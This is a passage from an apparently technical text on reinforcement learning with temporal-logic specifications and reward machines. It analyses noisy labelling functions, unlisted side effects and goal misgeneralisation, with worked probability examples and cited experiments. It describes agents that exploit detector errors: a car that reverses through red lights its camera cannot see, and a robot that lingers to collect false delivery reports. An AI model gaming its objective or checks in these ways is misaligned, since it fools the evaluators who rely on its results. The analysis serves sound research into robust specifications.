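The last change in the table removes starting points with no route to the goal, from which no policy can succeed. If the 80% covers only the starting points that AutoSpec kept, part of the improvement comes from leaving out these impossible cases. Designers who need the robot to work from every original starting point should test it on all of them.

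AutoSpec changes specifications without asking the designers. Showing them the proposed changes could be useful, because a proposal to remove a blocked room from the goal might alert them that the room is blocked. But AutoSpec proposes a change only when the success rate is low. The robot trained on the coffee formula with the missing "always" satisfies that formula every time, so AutoSpec would not propose a repair and the robot would keep breaking decorations.

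## Tests with wrong labels and changed environments

Even a formula that matches its writer's intent exactly can fail if the labelling function is wrong. According to *PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains agents to follow LTL instructions, most work in the field assumes a perfect labelling function, but in the real world perception software would have to estimate the labels. The method in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) estimates them by learning what each symbol means from a small set of example runs, then uses those meanings to compute rewards for reward-machine tasks. The objective therefore depends on the learned labelling function as well as the formula.

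### How small labelling errors add up

Suppose the coffee robot's camera wrongly reports "at the office" in 2% of the steps the robot spends in the corridor, independently at each step. If the robot picks up coffee and then spends 100 steps in the corridor, the probability of no false report is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. In the other 87% of runs, the automaton moves to "done". The training reward and any evaluation that uses the same camera both count these runs as deliveries, although the robot hasn't delivered the coffee.

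If the route to the office is safe, the robot gains nothing by lingering, because it gets the same false reports on the way and a true one when it arrives. But suppose the only route crosses a patch just ahead where the robot slides into a decoration 20% of the time. According to the labels, going straight to the office then succeeds in a little over 80% of runs, compared with 87% for lingering. Without a time limit, lingering satisfies the labelled formula with probability 1, so a reward that reproduces the satisfaction probability would favour lingering over any route with some risk.

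False reports of a decoration have the opposite effect, because they make good runs look like failures. If the camera reports a decoration that isn't there in 2% of steps, a 6-step run has an 89% chance of avoiding a false alarm and a 16-step run has a 72% chance. In the slippery office from earlier, the short route with its 5% risk then scores 0.95 × 0.89, or about 0.84, while the safe detour scores 0.72. A 2% rate of false alarms is therefore enough to reverse the ranking of the two routes.

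Real detectors often make the same mistake in the same place. The camera might mislabel only one corridor square in 50, where a cupboard looks like the office door, but do so every time. A robot wandering along the corridor would record about 2% errors. A robot that stands on that square gets the label "office" immediately in every run, and it may well learn to go there during training. The error rate measured before training can therefore be far lower than the trained policy's error rate.

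### Experiments with an unreliable detector

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways for an agent to track a reward machine's state when it can't rely on its labels. The simplest treats the most likely label as true at every step. The second keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it as if labeling errors were independent from step to step. The third trains a model to estimate the machine's state directly from the whole history. The table shows what the agents did in three of the four test environments.

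| Task | Most likely label | Independent updates | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up gold and take it to a depot | Digs up worthless pyrite and leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several places |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Make sure three kitchen chores are done | Does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Does the chores |

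The car has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label is always "no violation". The same group had described this loophole in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022).

The kitchen robot's mistake involves the same arithmetic as lingering in the corridor. Each chore has a 1 in 3 chance of being done already, and the robot can't check from outside. If it treats every step as a new, independent 1 in 3 chance, the probability it assigns to a given chore being done after t steps is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps it puts the probability that all three are done at about 95%, when the true probability is about 4%, so it has no incentive to go in.

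These agents misbehaved even though Li and colleagues gave them the true rewards during training. The detector affected only the agents' record of their progress. In the traffic task, the penalty for running a red light comes only when the car gets home, so a car whose record shows no violation probably can't connect the penalty with running the light.

True rewards did help in the fourth environment, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. The detectors were least certain near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and the agents learned to drive closer to the pillar. If the rewards had been computed from the detector's output, an agent would have had no such incentive to avoid places where the detector is wrong, and might have learned to go there.

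Averaged over eight runs, the agents that used the whole history learned about as fast and did about as well as agents with perfect labels in all four environments. They needed extra information to do this. Outside the gold-mining task, the researchers trained each model on 2,000 episodes with the correct labels and machine states. Each model predicts the state of one particular machine, so a new task needs a new model.

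### Learning the task from noisy reports

An agent may also have to learn the reward machine from its own experience. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) developed a method for learning it with unreliable sensors and tested the method on the office world and other environments.

Their worked example shows why even a good sensor can mislead. The grid has 108 squares, and 2 of them have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not the robot is at a machine. When it reports coffee, the probability that the report is true is

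(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

About a third of the reports are therefore false. For the office, which is a single square, the same calculation gives 0.48, so more than half of the reports would be false.

Parac and colleagues set their noise levels by this probability, which they call sensor confidence, and tested confidences of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. With two coffee machines on 108 squares, a sensor with a confidence of 0.8 is right about 99.5% of the time, so its error rate is about 0.5%, not 20%.

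They compared their method with ISA, an earlier method that assumes correct labels. In the main office experiments, only the sensors for the first event or events in each task were noisy:

| Task | ISA | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | Good without noise, much worse with it | About as good as with a correct, hand-written machine at all three levels, but slower to learn |
| Deliver coffee and mail | Good without noise, worse still with it | About as good as with a hand-written machine at all three levels |
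| Visit four places in order | Good without noise, fails to converge with it | Succeeds at 1 and 0.9, gets worse at 0.8 because of one difficult seed |

The paper presents these results as learning curves. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), an earlier version of the work, includes tests at confidences as low as 0.5. In that version too, the learned machines often matched hand-written ones, but they did worse in the noisiest setting of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest settings of the four-place task.

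Longer tasks are harder because every report has to be correct. At a confidence of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, worse on four and very badly on five. If each report is correct with probability 0.8, all five are correct only 33% of the time.

When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, agents with the correct hand-written machine did worse than agents that had learned their own. Every step carried a small chance of a false "coffee" and a false "office", so the estimated probability that the task was done gradually rose, and the software ended the episode once that estimate was high enough. The learned machine accumulated this probability more slowly, so a correct formula can be a poor choice for a particular detector.

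Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The average F1 scores were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations, where 1 means that a classifier detects every event and makes no false detections. The safety rule therefore depends on the least reliable label, decorations. Neither the learned nor the hand-written machine led to the best performance with these classifiers.

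The method assumes that the agent is always told correctly when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, for example by a human supervisor. Like the true rewards in the experiments by Li and colleagues, this information does not come from the detector. Designers whose only evidence of a delivery is the camera have no such information for correcting the detector.

### Writing out what a label means

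Some labelling errors come from the definition of a proposition, which is often hidden in code. LTLfMT, the logic that Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) use in *Do It for HER*, puts the definition into the formula. Their warehouse robot has to reach an object, check its identity and respect a weight limit, which they write as

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

Ordinary LTLf would represent this as a single proposition, such as "at the right box", and someone would have to write a program to evaluate it. In LTLfMT, an off-the-shelf solver evaluates the condition from the current values of the variables. STL also allows numerical inequalities, but LTLfMT can combine them with other kinds of data, such as identifiers and database entries, and with first-order quantifiers such as "for every box".

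The coffee formula could require the robot to be within a metre of the desk while carrying at least 200 grams. If the robot can weigh its load, it would no longer pass after dropping its cup. A colleague could also see from the formula what counts as a delivery and object to that definition.

The logic expands the conditions a designer can state more than the patterns over time. The software replaces each condition with a letter and builds an ordinary LTLf automaton. To keep the logic tractable, Olivieri and colleagues leave out the operators that compare a variable's current value with its value at the next step, which they consider unnecessary for rewards. But a designer who wants to forbid spills might need them, since "the cup never gets lighter" compares successive weights. Without them, she would have to add the previous weight to the robot's state.

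The solver also does not check its inputs. If the robot position it receives is off by two metres, an exact condition on that position gives the wrong answer. The experiments, on simulated parking and a robot arm, address a separate problem, learning from sparse rewards. On the hardest parking task, only one of the four learning methods found a successful policy.

### Damage that no proposition names

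A detailed definition of delivery doesn't cover harms that the designers never thought of. Suppose the robot's wheels scratch the wooden floor on the 6-step route but not on the 16-step detour, and there is no proposition for scratches. Both routes satisfy the formula with probability 1, but discounting favours the shorter one. The robot therefore learns to take the route that scratches the floor, and the evaluation gives that route a perfect score.

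Rewriting the formula with the same propositions can't fix this, because two runs with identical labels satisfy the same formulas, even if only one damaged the floor. The designers need a new proposition and a way to detect when it is true. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scoring rules from environments that leave a constraint implicit, and describes changing the environment as the usual remedy for the latter. Here, the designers could protect the floor with a mat.

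Hand-designed rewards can also miss harms that nobody listed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) calls this kind of unintended damage "side effects". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for covering users on the ground and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. A penalty for energy use would discourage this and might prevent some unlisted harms, but somebody still has to think to include it.

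People may notice the harm more easily with a hand-written reward, because a separately chosen measure may happen to detect it. A formula used for both training and testing can't, as with the dropped cup. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the real task measures separately from the training reward. For the coffee robot, a tester could photograph the building before and after each trial, which might reveal damage that no proposition covers.

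### A correct objective in a new building

A robot can also fail when the formula covers everything that matters and the labels are all correct. Suppose a blue carpet leads to the office in every training building. A robot that looks for the office and one that follows the carpet make the same coffee deliveries and earn the same rewards, so training does not favor either. In a new building where the carpet leads to the canteen, the carpet-following robot still avoids obstacles but takes the coffee to the canteen.

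This is goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues defined in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on Procgen, a set of randomly generated environments designed to produce agents that generalise well, but the agents still failed in slightly modified versions. More varied training reduced the problem.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralisation, where the agent becomes incompetent in the new environment. A robot that can't find its way around the new building may need only better navigation, but better navigation would just take the carpet follower to the canteen faster.

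The failure is closest to a learning shortfall that appears only when the environment changes. It doesn't fit neatly into translation or specification mismatch, because the objective is right in both buildings. Deriving the reward from a formula doesn't prevent the failure, because the formula can't distinguish between two policies that satisfy it equally well in every training building.

The formula can still help detect the failure, because testers can apply it unchanged in the new building. This works only if the labels are still correct in that building. A detector trained in the same buildings as the robot may have learned that blue carpet means "office". It would then label the canteen as the office, and the robot that follows the carpet would pass the test.

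*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training policies to minimise their largest regret across environments, instead of the usual objective of maximising average return. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in an environment and the return the policy gets there. Suppose each delivery is worth 1, and the carpet leads elsewhere in 1 of 1,000 training buildings. A policy that follows the carpet averages 0.999, so an algorithm that gets within 0.001 of the best average may produce it. Its regret is 0 in 999 buildings and 1 in the other, so minimising the largest regret rules it out.

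The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when an algorithm approximately maximises the average, but not when it minimises the largest regret. In randomly generated grid worlds, standard training on random layouts produced goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. The approach also depends on which buildings are available. If the carpet leads to the office in all of them, an agent that follows the carpet has zero regret in every building.

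### Agents tested on new formulas

Other researchers keep the propositions and change the instructions. *DeepLTL* (2024) trains one agent to follow many LTL formulas and tests it on new ones without further training. Some tests use randomly generated sequences of places to reach or avoid, while others use more complicated formulas, including tasks that never end. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) adds longer sequences and stricter safety requirements, and varies the complexity of the environment and the number of propositions. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) uses several agents, with a central planner that chooses the next subtasks and agents that each carry out their own part. The method generalised well to varied formulas and continued to work with more agents, though the central planner may limit how far it can scale.

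Training on many formulas may also reduce goal misgeneralisation. If the robot must sometimes go to the mail room and sometimes avoid the office, following the blue carpet fails on many training tasks. That would fit Langosco and colleagues' findings on varied training. But a new formula built from familiar propositions doesn't test whether the agent, or its detector, recognises an office that looks different.

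A complicated formula can also be an easier test than it looks. *DeepLTL* and *One Subgoal at a Time* both use this one:

(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d → F(e ∧ F(f ∧ F g))) U (h ∧ F i)

Until the agent reaches h, every visit to a, b, c or d must lead to e, then f, then g. After reaching h, the agent must go on to i. An agent that avoids a, b, c and d on its way to h and then goes to i satisfies the formula without following the sequence e, f, g. Its success is vacuous, like that of Bacchiani's agents that never stepped on "act". Starting the agent on a would again be the better test.
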